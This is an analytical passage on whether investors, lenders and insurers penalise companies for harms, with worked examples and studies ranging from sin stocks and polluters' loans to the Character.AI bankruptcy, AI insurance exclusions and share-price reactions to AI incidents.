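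Using a trade group's much higher count of ethical investment raised the effect on the cost of capital to only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*. In the simple formula, investors with about 83% of all wealth would have to join the boycott to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

The main evidence against such small numbers comes from sin stocks. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that investors with 12% of managed assets used some social screen in 2001. If they had all avoided sin companies, which made up about 2.5% of the market, the formula would give an effect of about one basis point, even with a correlation as low as 0.7. Hong and Kacperczyk measured an effect of 2 to 3 percentage points. Either most of the sin premium has another cause, such as the risk of lawsuits, or other investors step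 in much more slowly than the formula assumes. Hong and Kacperczyk favour the second explanation, at least in part. They cite a model in which fund managers charge 1 to 1.5% a year to study and trade individual shares, and prices can fall by 15% when investors who would hold a tenth of a company's shares stay away.

#### Reform or decline

A larger discount gives a firm more reason to reform, because reform can remove the discount. Hong and Kacperczyk describe a model by Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner in which a polluter can pay a fixed cost to become acceptable to ethical investors. Suppose a firm would be worth 1,000 without the boycott and could fix its product for 50. If the boycott has lowered its value by 0.55, reform would lose shareholders money. If the discount is 17%, as with sin stocks, reform would gain them 170 at a cost of 50. A tobacco company would have to leave the tobacco business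 to do this, but a power company could close its coal plants.

A discount that doesn't lead a company to reform may increase the harm it does. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2026) measured how much a company's environmental impact changes when its cost of capital changes, which they call impact elasticity. They found that cheaper capital had almost no effect on green companies, while more expensive capital made brown companies more polluting. When a brown company's cost of capital rose by one percentage point, its emissions rose by 6.2 tonnes per million dollars of sales, according to The Evidence-Based Investor. With other measures of the cost of capital, the increase was four to five tonnes.

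One possible reason is that cleaner equipment usually costs money now and saves money later. Suppose a filter costs 100 and saves 10.5 a year in fuel and fines for 20 years. At a cost of capital of 8%, the savings are worth 103 today, so the filter is worth buying. At 9% they are worth only 96, so the company keeps its old equipment.

A higher discount rate also reduces the present value of a delayed penalty. In the earlier example, the expected penalty of 95 falls to 72 if managers discount it at 10%. By raising the discount rate, a boycott meant to punish a harm can therefore give managers less reason to prevent it.

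Green companies have few emissions left to cut. In Hartzmark and Shue's data, the average high-emitting company has 257 times the emission intensity of the average low-emitting one. If the low emitter produces one tonne per million dollars of sales, halving its emissions saves half a tonne, while a 1% cut by the high emitter saves 2.6 tonnes. Investors who judge companies by percentage reductions will reward the low emitter more.

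Falling product prices could explain part of the association between expensive capital and high emissions per dollar of sales. When the price of oil falls, for example, an oil company's emissions per dollar of sales rise even if its production doesn't change, and its capital may also become more expensive.

A company can also pollute more per dollar of sales without polluting more in total. Advisor Perspectives' *Why ESG Funds Have Outperformed* (2022) summarises research by David Ardia and three co-authors in which green companies invested more and brown companies invested less, apparently because their capital costs differed. If a brown company emits 2% more per dollar of sales but sells 5% less, its total emissions fall by about 3%. Whether overall emissions fall then depends on who makes the products it no longer sells.

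The unintended damage must also be tiny if Berk and van Binsbergen are right about the size of the effect. Hartzmark and Shue's estimate implies that a 0.44 basis point increase in the cost of capital would add only about 27 kilograms of emissions per million dollars of sales. Their finding matters more for banks and large funds that can noticeably change a company's borrowing costs. Evidence on loans and bonds can test more directly whether such lenders have that effect.

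Berk and van Binsbergen suggest that socially conscious investors should buy shares in harmful companies and use their votes to change policy. This could work even if the cost of capital doesn't change, but the investors would need enough votes to win, and shareholders would have to know about the harm and accept lower profits when the harm is profitable.

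## What lenders, insurers and limited liability change

Banks and bondholders have their own reason to worry about disasters. If a risky product succeeds, shareholders keep the extra profit and lenders get only the agreed interest. If it fails badly enough, both lose money.

Suppose a firm has assets worth $V$ and owes $D$. When the debt falls due,

$$\text{lenders receive } \min(V, D), \qquad \text{shareholders receive } \max(V - D,\ 0)$$

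A firm with assets of 100 and debt of 40 has shares worth 60. Its managers are considering a product that would make the firm worth either 170 or 20, with equal chances. The firm's average value would fall to 95, but shareholders would end up with 130 or nothing, an average of 65, so they would gain 5. Lenders would get 40 or 20, an average of 30, and lose 10.

Lenders who foresee losses from a hidden long-run harm can charge higher interest, demand collateral or lend for a shorter time. Higher interest gives the firm a reason to avoid the harm, but collateral and short loans may only move the loss to someone else.

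### Loans after false accounts

Banks charge a firm more to borrow once it admits that its accounts were wrong. Graham, Li and Qiu (2007), in *Corporate Misreporting and Bank Loan Contracting*, compared 2,451 loans that 237 companies took out before and after correcting their accounts. The average interest charged above the rate at which banks lent to one another rose from 1.41 percentage points to 2.23.

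Some of that rise could come from changes in the firms, the loans or the economy. After controlling for these, Graham and colleagues estimate an increase of 46%, or 65 basis points, which would cost $2.6 million a year on the average loan of $404 million. This may be too low, because their equation predicts the logarithm of the spread. A coefficient of 0.462 therefore implies an increase of $e^{0.462} - 1$, or 59%, about 83 basis points. The increase was nearly 50% larger after fraud, but only about 19 of the firms were in the fraud group.

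The banks also shortened their loans, from an average of 45 months to 35, and demanded collateral more often. Firms that could no longer borrow at all have no later loans in the data, so the full penalty may be larger. Because the comparison is between loans made before and after the correction, it can't show whether banks were already charging these firms more than honest ones while the accounts were false.

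### Loans to polluters

Banks penalize pollution much less than false accounts, which deceive the bank itself. Pollution mostly hurts people who have nothing to do with the loan. Chava (2012), in *Environmental Externalities and Cost of Capital*, examined 5,879 bank loans from 1992 to 2007 and found that firms with hazardous-waste problems paid spreads 12 to 13% higher than similar firms. The average spread was 125 basis points, so the difference was about 16 basis points, or roughly $0.9 million a year on the average loan of $568 million.

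Firms with climate problems also seemed to pay spreads about 15% higher, but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 3% when Chava compared firms within the same industry. Banks may have been charging whole industries more, which would give a firm little reason to become cleaner than its competitors.

The banks may not have been worried about losing their money. Firms with environmental problems were no more likely than others to go bankrupt between 1990 and 2008, and *How Does a Firm's Environmental Profile Impact Its Cost of Equity* (Chava 2018) adds that they were no more likely to have their credit downgraded. But large firms seldom fail, so comparing bankruptcies could easily miss a small extra risk. The banks may instead have been protecting their reputations. Campaigners had persuaded some bank customers to cut up their credit cards and post them back, and loans to firms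 with environmental problems involved fewer banks. Chava thinks the results fit this explanation but does not rule out risk.

### Long bonds and rising seas

The loans in both studies lasted less than four years on average, and a bank that expects repayment in 2030 has little reason to ask whether a product will have caused harm by 2040.

American counties, cities and school districts borrow for much longer through municipal bonds, some of which run for 30 years. Bonds from a town that may flood can show whether lenders consider a distant loss, even though the town isn't harming anyone. Painter (2020), in *An inconvenient cost*, found that counties exposed to climate change paid more than others to issue long-term bonds but not short-term ones. Long-term borrowing cost 23.4 basis points more when the expected yearly damage from sea-level rise was higher by 1% of local economic output. The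 gap grew after the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, drew attention to the subject.

The contrast between long and short bonds is weaker than it first appears. Before publication, Painter (2019) reported in *Climate Change and Asset Prices* an effect of 33.9 basis points for long bonds and a statistically insignificant 9.3 for short ones, using a logarithmic measure of exposure. If the two estimates are independent, they differ by only about 1.35 standard errors, which chance could explain.

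Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues raised a more serious objection in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields* (2022). They obtained Painter's data, estimated the effect separately for each year, and found that it was strongest in 2009, at the end of the recession. For long bonds, the only other significant years were 2011, when exposed counties paid less, and 2017. Exposed places may have paid more in 2009 because the recession hit them harder. The measure of exposure also covers only 17 metropolitan areas and treats inland towns like their neighbours on the coast. An effect of 23.4 basis points would mean that investors expected exposed places to lose about a quarter of the value of the revenue behind their bonds, far more than the forecasts of flood damage implied.

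Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared the bonds of school districts in the same county in the same month. They found no reliable effect of exposure to sea-level rise until 2013, when scientists' worst-case forecasts were rising. In 2015, a district whose share of homes exposed to six feet of sea-level rise was ten percentage points higher paid 5.3 basis points more on its bonds, or 9% of the average spread. The estimate fell to 2.2 basis points when they included districts with patchier trading data.

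The extra cost was larger for longer-term bonds. It also followed the spread of scientific forecasts for sea-level rise more closely than it followed the middle forecast. Lenders should behave this way, because they lose money if the sea rises much faster than expected and gain nothing if it rises more slowly.

So lenders can price a distant loss, at least modestly. But they had public maps showing which houses would flood, and the borrowers could not move. Lenders don't have comparable information about a harm that only the firm knows about.

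### When the claim exceeds the assets

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever the firm owes. Take the firm with assets of 100 and debt of 40 again, and suppose there is a 5% chance that its product causes a harm for which victims can claim 200. The shareholders' expected loss, ignoring delay, is

$$q \times \min(L,\ V - D) = 0.05 \times 60 = 3$$

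If the harm happens, the firm owes 240 in total but has only 100. When the victims' claims rank equally with the debt, everyone receives about 42% of what the firm owes them. Lenders get 16.7 and lose 23.3, which is an expected loss of about 1.2 after weighting by the probability of the harm. Victims get 83.3 and lose about 117.

| | Shareholders' expected loss | Lenders' expected loss | Victims' expected loss | Unpaid to victims if the harm happens |
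|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of 200 | 3 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 117 |
| Claim of 400 | 3 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 309 |
| Claim of 200, lenders hold collateral | 3 | 0 | 7 | 140 |
| Claim of 200, product in a subsidiary with assets of 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 190 |

Doubling the claim leaves the shareholders' loss at 3. A product that could injure 400 people would cost them no more than one that could injure 200, so they have no financial reason to pay for a safety measure that would halve the number of victims.

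Lenders can restore some of shareholders' incentive to avoid harm. If lenders recognise the danger and add their expected loss of 1.2 to the interest, shareholders bear 4.2 of the expected harm of 10. But if lenders take collateral worth the full 40, they can collect it before the victims receive anything, so they needn't charge for the danger. Collateral therefore protects lenders at the victims' expense. The banks that Graham and colleagues studied often asked for it after a firm corrected its accounts.

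#### Asbestos and a spin-off

The American asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, when it could still pay its ordinary bills but faced about 16,500 lawsuits and expected tens of thousands more. The bankruptcy plan set up a trust for victims, which eventually owned about 80% of the company's shares. The original shareholders therefore lost most of their stake, yet since 1995 the trust has paid most claimants 10% or less of what it calculates their claims are worth.

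A firm can also try to separate its valuable assets from its liabilities before the claims arrive, as in the last row of the table. The oil company Kerr-McGee was liable for pollution at chemical plants, uranium mines and wood-treatment sites across the United States. In 2005 and 2006 it moved these liabilities and its pigment business into a new company, Tronox, and gave up its shares in Tronox. Another oil company, Anadarko, bought Kerr-McGee a few months later for about $16 billion. Tronox went bankrupt in 2009.

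In this case the separation failed. A judge ruled in 2013 that Kerr-McGee had improperly moved its assets out of its creditors' reach, and Anadarko agreed the next year to pay $5.15 billion. But private creditors usually have only about four years to challenge such a transfer. Tronox went bankrupt within three years, but a firm that spins off a product whose victims fall ill 15 years later has a much better chance of keeping its assets.

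### Character.AI

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Several families had sued it, saying their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using the chatbots, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that state attorneys general have accused the company of marketing the product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks".

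Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and possible legal liabilities. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by 404 Media. Computing cost about $7 million a month from January to August 2026, while total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. Character.AI would probably have run out of money even without lawsuits, so its failure is weak evidence that harming users bankrupts an AI company. It is more useful as an example of what claimants can expect when an AI company fails for any reason.

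At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for Character.ai's app, brand and AI models. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. Both figures come from Character.ai's own *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court has scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

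Character.AI announced in the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. If the judge agrees, the new owner can keep running the chatbots without being liable for what they did before the sale. The families would have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds and whatever else remains in the old company.

The two bids would bring in at most about $45 million in cash. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that the company estimates its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. If every creditor ranked equally, each would get 45 to 90 cents on the dollar, but the true figure is likely to be lower. In August the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and at that rate it would lose another $21 million to $24 million between the filing and 31 December, when it expects to complete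 the sales.

Bankruptcy lawyers and lenders with collateral are paid before ordinary creditors. Claims for injury or death normally rank with those of ordinary creditors, and the bankruptcy pauses the families' lawsuits against the company. Bot Mutiny found nothing in the early filings about how the company would treat those suits. Forty-two attorneys general have filed an objection, but it concerns users' chat histories, not compensation.

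In January 2026, some families who had sued Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with both companies. Google can pay its share. Anything Character.AI still owes under such a settlement would normally be another unsecured claim.

Investors in Character.AI did better, because Google paid $2.7 billion, about 60 times the cash from the auction, to license the company's technology in 2024, and much of the money reportedly went to buying out early shareholders. Creditors can recover a payout to shareholders only in limited circumstances, such as when it left the company unable to pay its debts.

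### Insurance against the harm

For the families, a liability insurance policy could be worth more than the auction, because an insurer pays even when the firm can't. Insurance can also make shareholders pay for a harm before it happens. Suppose the firm in the example insures the first 150 of the possible claim of 200. A fair premium is 5% of 150, or 7.5. If the harm occurs, the insurer pays 150 and the firm pays the other 50 out of its own assets, so the victims and the lenders receive everything they are owed. The shareholders' expected cost is now

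$$7.5 + 0.05 \times 50 = 10$$

which is the whole expected harm. Without insurance it was 3, so shareholders would rather not buy the policy. They may have to if a law, a lender or a large customer insists.

Insurers don't look very far ahead either. The insurance group Berkshire Hathaway told its shareholders in 2015, in a passage Painter quotes, that it normally writes policies for one year and then reprices them. Premiums can therefore rise quickly once claims start, but they need not reflect injuries that nobody will claim for until 2040. Asbestos was different because many old policies covered any injury that occurred during the policy period, no matter when the victim sued. Insurers were still paying claims on those policies decades later, and some now worry that the same could happen with AI.

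#### The AI exclusions

In 2025 the American insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An insurer that adds them to a firm's general liability policy does not have to pay when a chatbot's output leads to an injury.

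Some insurers, by contrast, are taking on AI risks. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for failures of AI systems, with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. The amounts available are still small compared with what a large developer might owe. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in 2025, when investors valued the company at $500 billion.

It is tempting to read the exclusions as a forecast that AI will do a great deal of harm, but insurers could have good reason to avoid these risks even if they expected average losses to be modest. They rely on losses at different customers being mostly unrelated. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, $n$ is the number of policies and $\rho$ is the correlation between their losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is

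$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If an insurer sells 10,000 unrelated policies and the loss on each has a standard deviation of $s$, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of 1% of $s$. A correlation of only 0.01 between the losses raises that to about 10%. Thousands of businesses now use the same few AI models, so one fault could lead to claims from many of them in the same month.

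An exclusion also removes the same cover from careful and careless developers, so it does not single out the harmful firm. Its effect depends on how much money the firm has. A rich developer without insurance has to pay its victims itself, which gives it more reason to be careful, but the victims of a small uninsured developer may get very little. Most of the affected policies belong to businesses that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. They might respond by demanding that the developer provide evidence of safety or promise to cover their losses.

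### What lenders to AI companies worry about

Lenders to AI companies have worried mainly about debt. A convenient measure is the price of a credit default swap, a contract that works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee and receives compensation if the company defaults. The fee gives a rough estimate of the yearly chance of default:

$$\text{chance of default} \approx \frac{\text{yearly fee}}{1 - \text{share of the debt that lenders recover}}$$

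Five-year protection against a default by Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, cost about 0.4% of the insured debt a year in mid-2025 and about 1.25% in late November, the highest price since 2009. If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, as traders usually assume, these prices imply that the chance of default rose from about 0.7% a year to 2.1%. Traders also charge for bearing the risk, so the true chance was probably lower.

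In September Oracle had sold $18 billion of bonds, and banks were lending tens of billions more for data centres that it planned to rent. Much of its future revenue depended on OpenAI, which was losing money. Some of the banks bought default protection to limit their exposure to Oracle, which pushed up the price of that protection further. Protection on Microsoft and Alphabet stayed much cheaper, even though far more people use their AI assistants than use anything Oracle makes. This suggests that traders were not thinking mainly about harm to users.

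Oracle's lenders could still lose money indirectly if lawsuits over harm crippled OpenAI, because Oracle would be left with expensive data centres and no tenant. Investors can't tell from the price of default protection how much reflects that risk and how much reflects the simpler risk that OpenAI's revenue grows too slowly to pay the rent.

On 30 October 2025, a day after explicitly warning about the trials over harm to young users, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and received orders for about $125 billion. The bondholders had good reason to stay calm, because Meta's shareholders would have had to lose more than $1.5 trillion before the company could no longer cover its debts. Meta later agreed to pay the states $18 billion, a little over 1% of that amount.

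## How markets price AI incidents and AI risk

Shareholders lose money before lenders do, so if investors penalise companies for harmful AI systems, the penalty should show up in share prices first. The simplest way to look for it is to check share prices in the days after an AI system fails publicly.

### Share prices after an AI failure

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Share prices fell on average, and fell further at small companies and after more recent failures. Accuracy failures cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

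This order fits the rule that harm to customers costs a firm more than harm to outsiders. A customer who gets wrong answers can cancel a subscription, but the people a biased hiring program turns down may never have bought anything from the company. The order doesn't match how serious the harms are, since a safety failure can kill someone and a wrong answer is often just a nuisance. It may also be partly due to chance. Dividing 120 cases into four types leaves about 30 of each. If individual results have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two averages of 30 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which is enough to make neighbouring types swap places.

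Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report that shares in the five American firms they studied fell by an average of 21% after AI incidents. That is about 70 times the average three-day loss of 0.3% that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found after cyber-attacks, and close to the 25% fall at the first hint of an accounting fraud.

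The average loss across five firms is weak evidence of what a sixth would lose. If four of them had lost 5% each and the other had lost 85%, the average would still be 21%. The margin of error is also large. If the individual losses had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error would be $20/\sqrt{5}$, or about 9 points. With so few firms, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.8 standard errors either way, from a loss of 46% to a gain of 4%.

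These five firms also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than firms without AI incidents. The incidents may have damaged the five firms, or firms already in trouble may have been more careless with AI and had other bad news at the same time.

Durongkadej and his co-authors found that the damage spread to the rest of the financial industry, which lost 0.13% over three days. If the industry's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 0.5%, the average over five separate three-day periods has a standard error of about 0.4%, three times the estimated loss. In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck found a similar average return even for routine news, −0.176% over three days across 526 AI-related announcements by large European companies.

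Share prices may also react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding by Tianqi Jiang and three co-authors. Prices should react less if investors read the warnings and deduct part of the loss from the share price in advance, although the total loss is then no smaller.

Company size could produce the same pattern. Allmendinger and colleagues found that eight companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, accounted for 87% of the incidents involving a type of risk that appeared in company filings. Companies that large lose a smaller percentage of their value from any given failure, whether or not they disclosed the risk.

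### When the news moves the benchmark

An event study compares a company's share with a market or industry index, on the assumption that the news about the company doesn't affect the index. AI news often does. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, explain how this distorts the estimate. If $d$ is the true effect of the news on the share, $s$ is its effect on the index, and $\beta$ is the share's usual sensitivity to the index, then

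$$\text{estimated abnormal return} = d - \beta s$$

Suppose a company's AI model fails badly and the true effect on its shares is −10%, with a $\beta$ of 1.

| How investors see other companies | Effect on the index | Estimated abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| The failure says nothing about them | 0% | −10% |
| Competitors will gain customers | +2% | −12% |
| Competitors' models may have the same fault | −4% | −6% |
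| The whole industry has the same fault | −10% | 0% |

The last row matters most for a hidden long-run harm. If researchers showed that all AI assistants gradually worsen their users' judgement, shares in all the developers might fall together, and an event study that measured them against an index of AI companies would find no penalty.

Both kinds of spillover occur in practice. When Intel announced long delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its competitor AMD rose by 17%. When the American drug regulator approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug in June 2021, shares in Eli Lilly, which was developing a similar drug, rose along with Biogen's.

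AI news can also affect share prices in other industries. In February 2026 Anthropic released an add-on that lets Claude review contracts and other legal documents, and shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Anthropic had no listed shares at the time, so an event study of the company itself was impossible.

A researcher can remove the affected competitors from the index, but this requires judging which ones the news affected. They can instead use only a broad market index, but it may itself contain several very large AI companies. Looking at price changes within minutes of the news is a third option, but it helps only when the news arrives all at once.

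Campos Martins, in *Measuring AI Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, separates shocks that affect only the AI industry from those that affect every industry at once. The AI shocks in the sample coincided with acquisitions, new products, new versions of existing products, and regulation. Harm to users is not on that list, which suggests that such harm had not yet moved share prices across the industry enough to stand out.

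### The release of ChatGPT

Studies of AI failures can't detect a discount that investors applied before anything went wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for such a discount around OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They argue that the release showed investors how useful AI could be and drew their attention to dangers such as leaked data, discrimination and false information. If so, investors should have marked down the shares of companies that seemed likely to use AI carelessly.

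Ceccarelli and Wang measured carefulness with the ESG ratings that MSCI had published before ChatGPT's release. They left out technology companies because ChatGPT affected their prospects in too many other ways. The results therefore apply to companies that mostly use AI, such as retailers and manufacturers, not those that develop it.

In their model, the chance that a company suffers a costly accident is

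$$p = p_0 + \eta\, z\,(1-s)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the chance without AI, $z$ is how heavily the company uses AI, $s$ is how well it manages social risks, and $\eta$ measures how dangerous AI is in careless hands. Both $z$ and $s$ run from 0 to 1. Because of the square, improving $s$ from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance almost twice as much as improving it from 0.5 to 0.8. When investors raise their estimate of $\eta$, the worst-managed companies should lose the most, especially if they use a lot of AI.

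The share prices of about 1,800 American companies largely fit this prediction. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, companies in the bottom fifth of ESG scores had an average abnormal return of −2.9%, while those in the top fifth averaged about 1.0%. The gap between these raw averages is about four points, although the paper's abstract presents that figure as already adjusted for differences in exposure to AI. Controlling for industry, size, debt, profitability and a few other characteristics reduces the gap to about three points. Among the companies with data on their exposure to AI, it is 2.3 points.

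Most of the gap came from the worst-rated companies, which did 2.3 points worse than the middle fifth. The other groups didn't differ reliably from the middle. The penalty was about 4.8 points larger for badly rated companies with high exposure to AI, meaning those in the top half for growth in AI staff, for the share of work that AI could do and for the amount of data they held. Among the environmental, social and governance scores, only the social score mattered. Scores for privacy and data security were most strongly related to returns.

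#### Lower profits or a higher required return

Ceccarelli and Wang wanted to know whether investors had started to expect lower profits from the badly rated companies or to demand a higher return. They first looked at how analysts' earnings forecasts changed over the next three months. One-year, five-year and long-term forecasts all changed by similar amounts for companies with low ESG scores and companies with high ones.

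Ceccarelli and Wang then looked at options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so a put with a fixed price far below today's share price works like insurance against a crash. After the release, crash insurance became more expensive relative to insurance against smaller falls for companies with low ESG scores, compared with other companies. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, but a related measure of how heavily option prices are weighted towards large losses gave a clearer result. They concluded that investors had started to demand a premium for the risk of a rare AI disaster.

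If investors demand a higher return, they should on average receive it later. Ceccarelli and Wang formed a portfolio that bought the companies with the lowest ESG scores and shorted those with the highest. Over 2023 and 2024, it gained about 55% among companies with high exposure to AI and about 16% among those with low exposure. After adjustment for the usual factors, only the high-exposure portfolio earned an abnormal return, of 0.08% to 0.09% a day.

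They found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Press reports linked the dismissal to disagreements about safety, and Altman returned within five days. Over a four-day period around the news, a company whose ESG score was one standard deviation higher did about half a percentage point better, and the difference was again larger among companies with high exposure to AI.

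#### Other explanations

The timing of the reaction to ChatGPT raises doubts about its cause. The table below shows the extra abnormal return for each point of MSCI's ESG score, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Trading days counted | Extra return per ESG point | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 before to 1 after | 0.23% | 1.2 |
| 1 before to 3 after | 0.38% | 1.7 |
| 1 before to 5 after | 0.52% | 2.1 |
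| 1 before to 10 after | 0.80% | 2.8 |
| 1 before to 15 after | 0.75% | 2.7 |

The effect is not statistically significant in the first three days after ChatGPT's release. People may have needed time to try it, but a longer period also includes more unrelated news. On the day of the release, the chair of the US Federal Reserve signalled that interest rates would rise more slowly, and the S&P 500 rose about 3%. The Federal Reserve's next rate decision came at the end of the ten days after the release.

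Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for each company's debt and its sensitivity to the market, which should remove part of the effect of this news. They also used a test that allows for shares moving together, and found that chance would produce a relation this strong only about 1% of the time. Neither step can prove that ChatGPT was the cause. The result also depends on the choice of rating, since Sustainalytics ratings alone gave a weaker and statistically insignificant result.

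Unchanged earnings forecasts are weak evidence that expected profits hadn't changed. Analysts usually forecast what a company will earn in a normal year, so a slightly higher chance of disaster might not affect their figures. If investors had raised their estimate of the chance that the company would lose a fifth of its value from 1% to 11%, a fair price would fall by 2% even if they didn't demand a higher return.

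The change in option prices was no larger for companies with high exposure to AI, so it doesn't settle the question either. Ceccarelli and Wang suggest that options data are too noisy to show the difference, or that investors became more worried about poorly managed companies in general. But the second explanation is hard to distinguish from a worry unrelated to AI.

The later returns look too large to be a reward for risk. An abnormal return of 0.085% a day comes to about 42% over 500 trading days. If investors had demanded that return for holding badly rated shares, the price of those shares would first have had to fall by about 30% relative to well-rated ones, since $1/1.42$ is about 0.70. After ChatGPT's release, badly rated companies with high exposure to AI fell only about five points further than other companies with high exposure. Most of the later gain therefore probably surprised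 investors. The companies may have been lucky, or careless use of AI may have been more profitable than investors expected, as pollution seems to have been.

Ceccarelli and Wang are fairly cautious about these returns. They built the portfolio from the extremes of a group of only 211 companies, and they do not claim to have found a new risk that investors price. Their evidence that badly rated companies fell behind in December 2022 is stronger than their evidence about why.

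### Newspaper coverage as a measure of risk

Investors have the most reason to demand a premium for AI dangers that affect many companies at once. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) tested whether they do, using news coverage to measure how these dangers change from day to day.

Shen searched about 387,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and found 7,787 that used both a word for AI and a word for risk. The share of such articles rose from 0.3% in 2016 to 7.7% in 2025. Shen used a statistical model to sort the articles' vocabulary into 18 topics, dropped four that had little to do with harm from AI, and matched the other 14 to a standard list of AI risks by comparing the meaning of their words.

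This produced four daily measures of news, covering privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then took the unexpected part of each measure, $F_t$, and estimated how each share responded to it over the previous three months:

$$R_{i,t} - R_{f,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i F_t + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$ and $R_{f,t}$ is the return on a safe asset. If investors care about the risk, shares with a high $\beta_i$ should later earn different returns from shares with a low $\beta_i$.

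Of Shen's four measures, only sensitivity to misinformation news was reliably related to returns. Shares in the top fifth of sensitivity beat those in the bottom fifth by 0.49 to 0.57% a month, or about 6 to 7% a year, after adjustment for other factors. The relation remained positive and significant in 30 versions of a further test.

The measure's name is misleading, however. The measure comes from a single topic about elections, government policy and regulation, and it peaked with news such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order on AI. Shen therefore interprets a rise as a sign that policy has become clearer. Shares that do well when policy becomes clearer do badly when it becomes more uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

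Shares that rose with the measure earned a higher return, which supports some interpretation of this kind. If the measure tracked harm from misinformation, those shares would protect their owners against bad news, and investors should accept a lower return on them. But more coverage of regulation doesn't always mean clearer policy, since newspapers also write a lot about a law when nobody knows what it will require.

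The premium may not exist. Before adjustment for other factors, the difference in returns was 0.43% a month and statistically insignificant. The sensitivities also barely lasted. The top and bottom fifths differed in sensitivity by 0.0915 when Shen sorted the shares, but by only 0.0044, about 5% as much, in the following month, when Shen measured their returns. Most of the original difference was apparently noise. The 30 tests reuse the same shares and the same ten years of news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

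None of the newspaper's topics matched the categories for AI system failures or for harm from people's interaction with AI, which includes relying on it too much. Shen therefore couldn't build a measure for either. An assistant that slowly worsens its users' judgement belongs in the interaction category, so this study can't show whether investors would price that risk.

### What companies tell investors

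Investors can read about a company's AI risks in its filings. Companies registered with the SEC must describe the risks that matter to investors and can face legal liability if the description misleads. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

Allmendinger and his colleagues compared these warnings with actual AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had made or used the systems involved. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and warnings into 24 types of risk, and the main model's classifications closely matched a human's on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, a company had made filings both before and after the incident, so the researchers could check whether it had ever warned of that type of risk.

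| | Warned before the incident | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| Warned in the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Did not warn in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

For half of the incidents, companies' filings never disclosed the relevant type of risk. Filings disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and successful hacks, but for only 2% of "social system harms", which include disinformation, mass surveillance and damage to the news media.

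Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 illustrate the difference between disclosed and undisclosed risks. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned of in its filings. That month, changes to Google's search engine also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in any filing before or after.

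Companies that listed more risks would cover more incidents of every kind by chance. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. Under this random matching, companies would have warned of 29% of social system harms beforehand, but they had actually warned of 1%.

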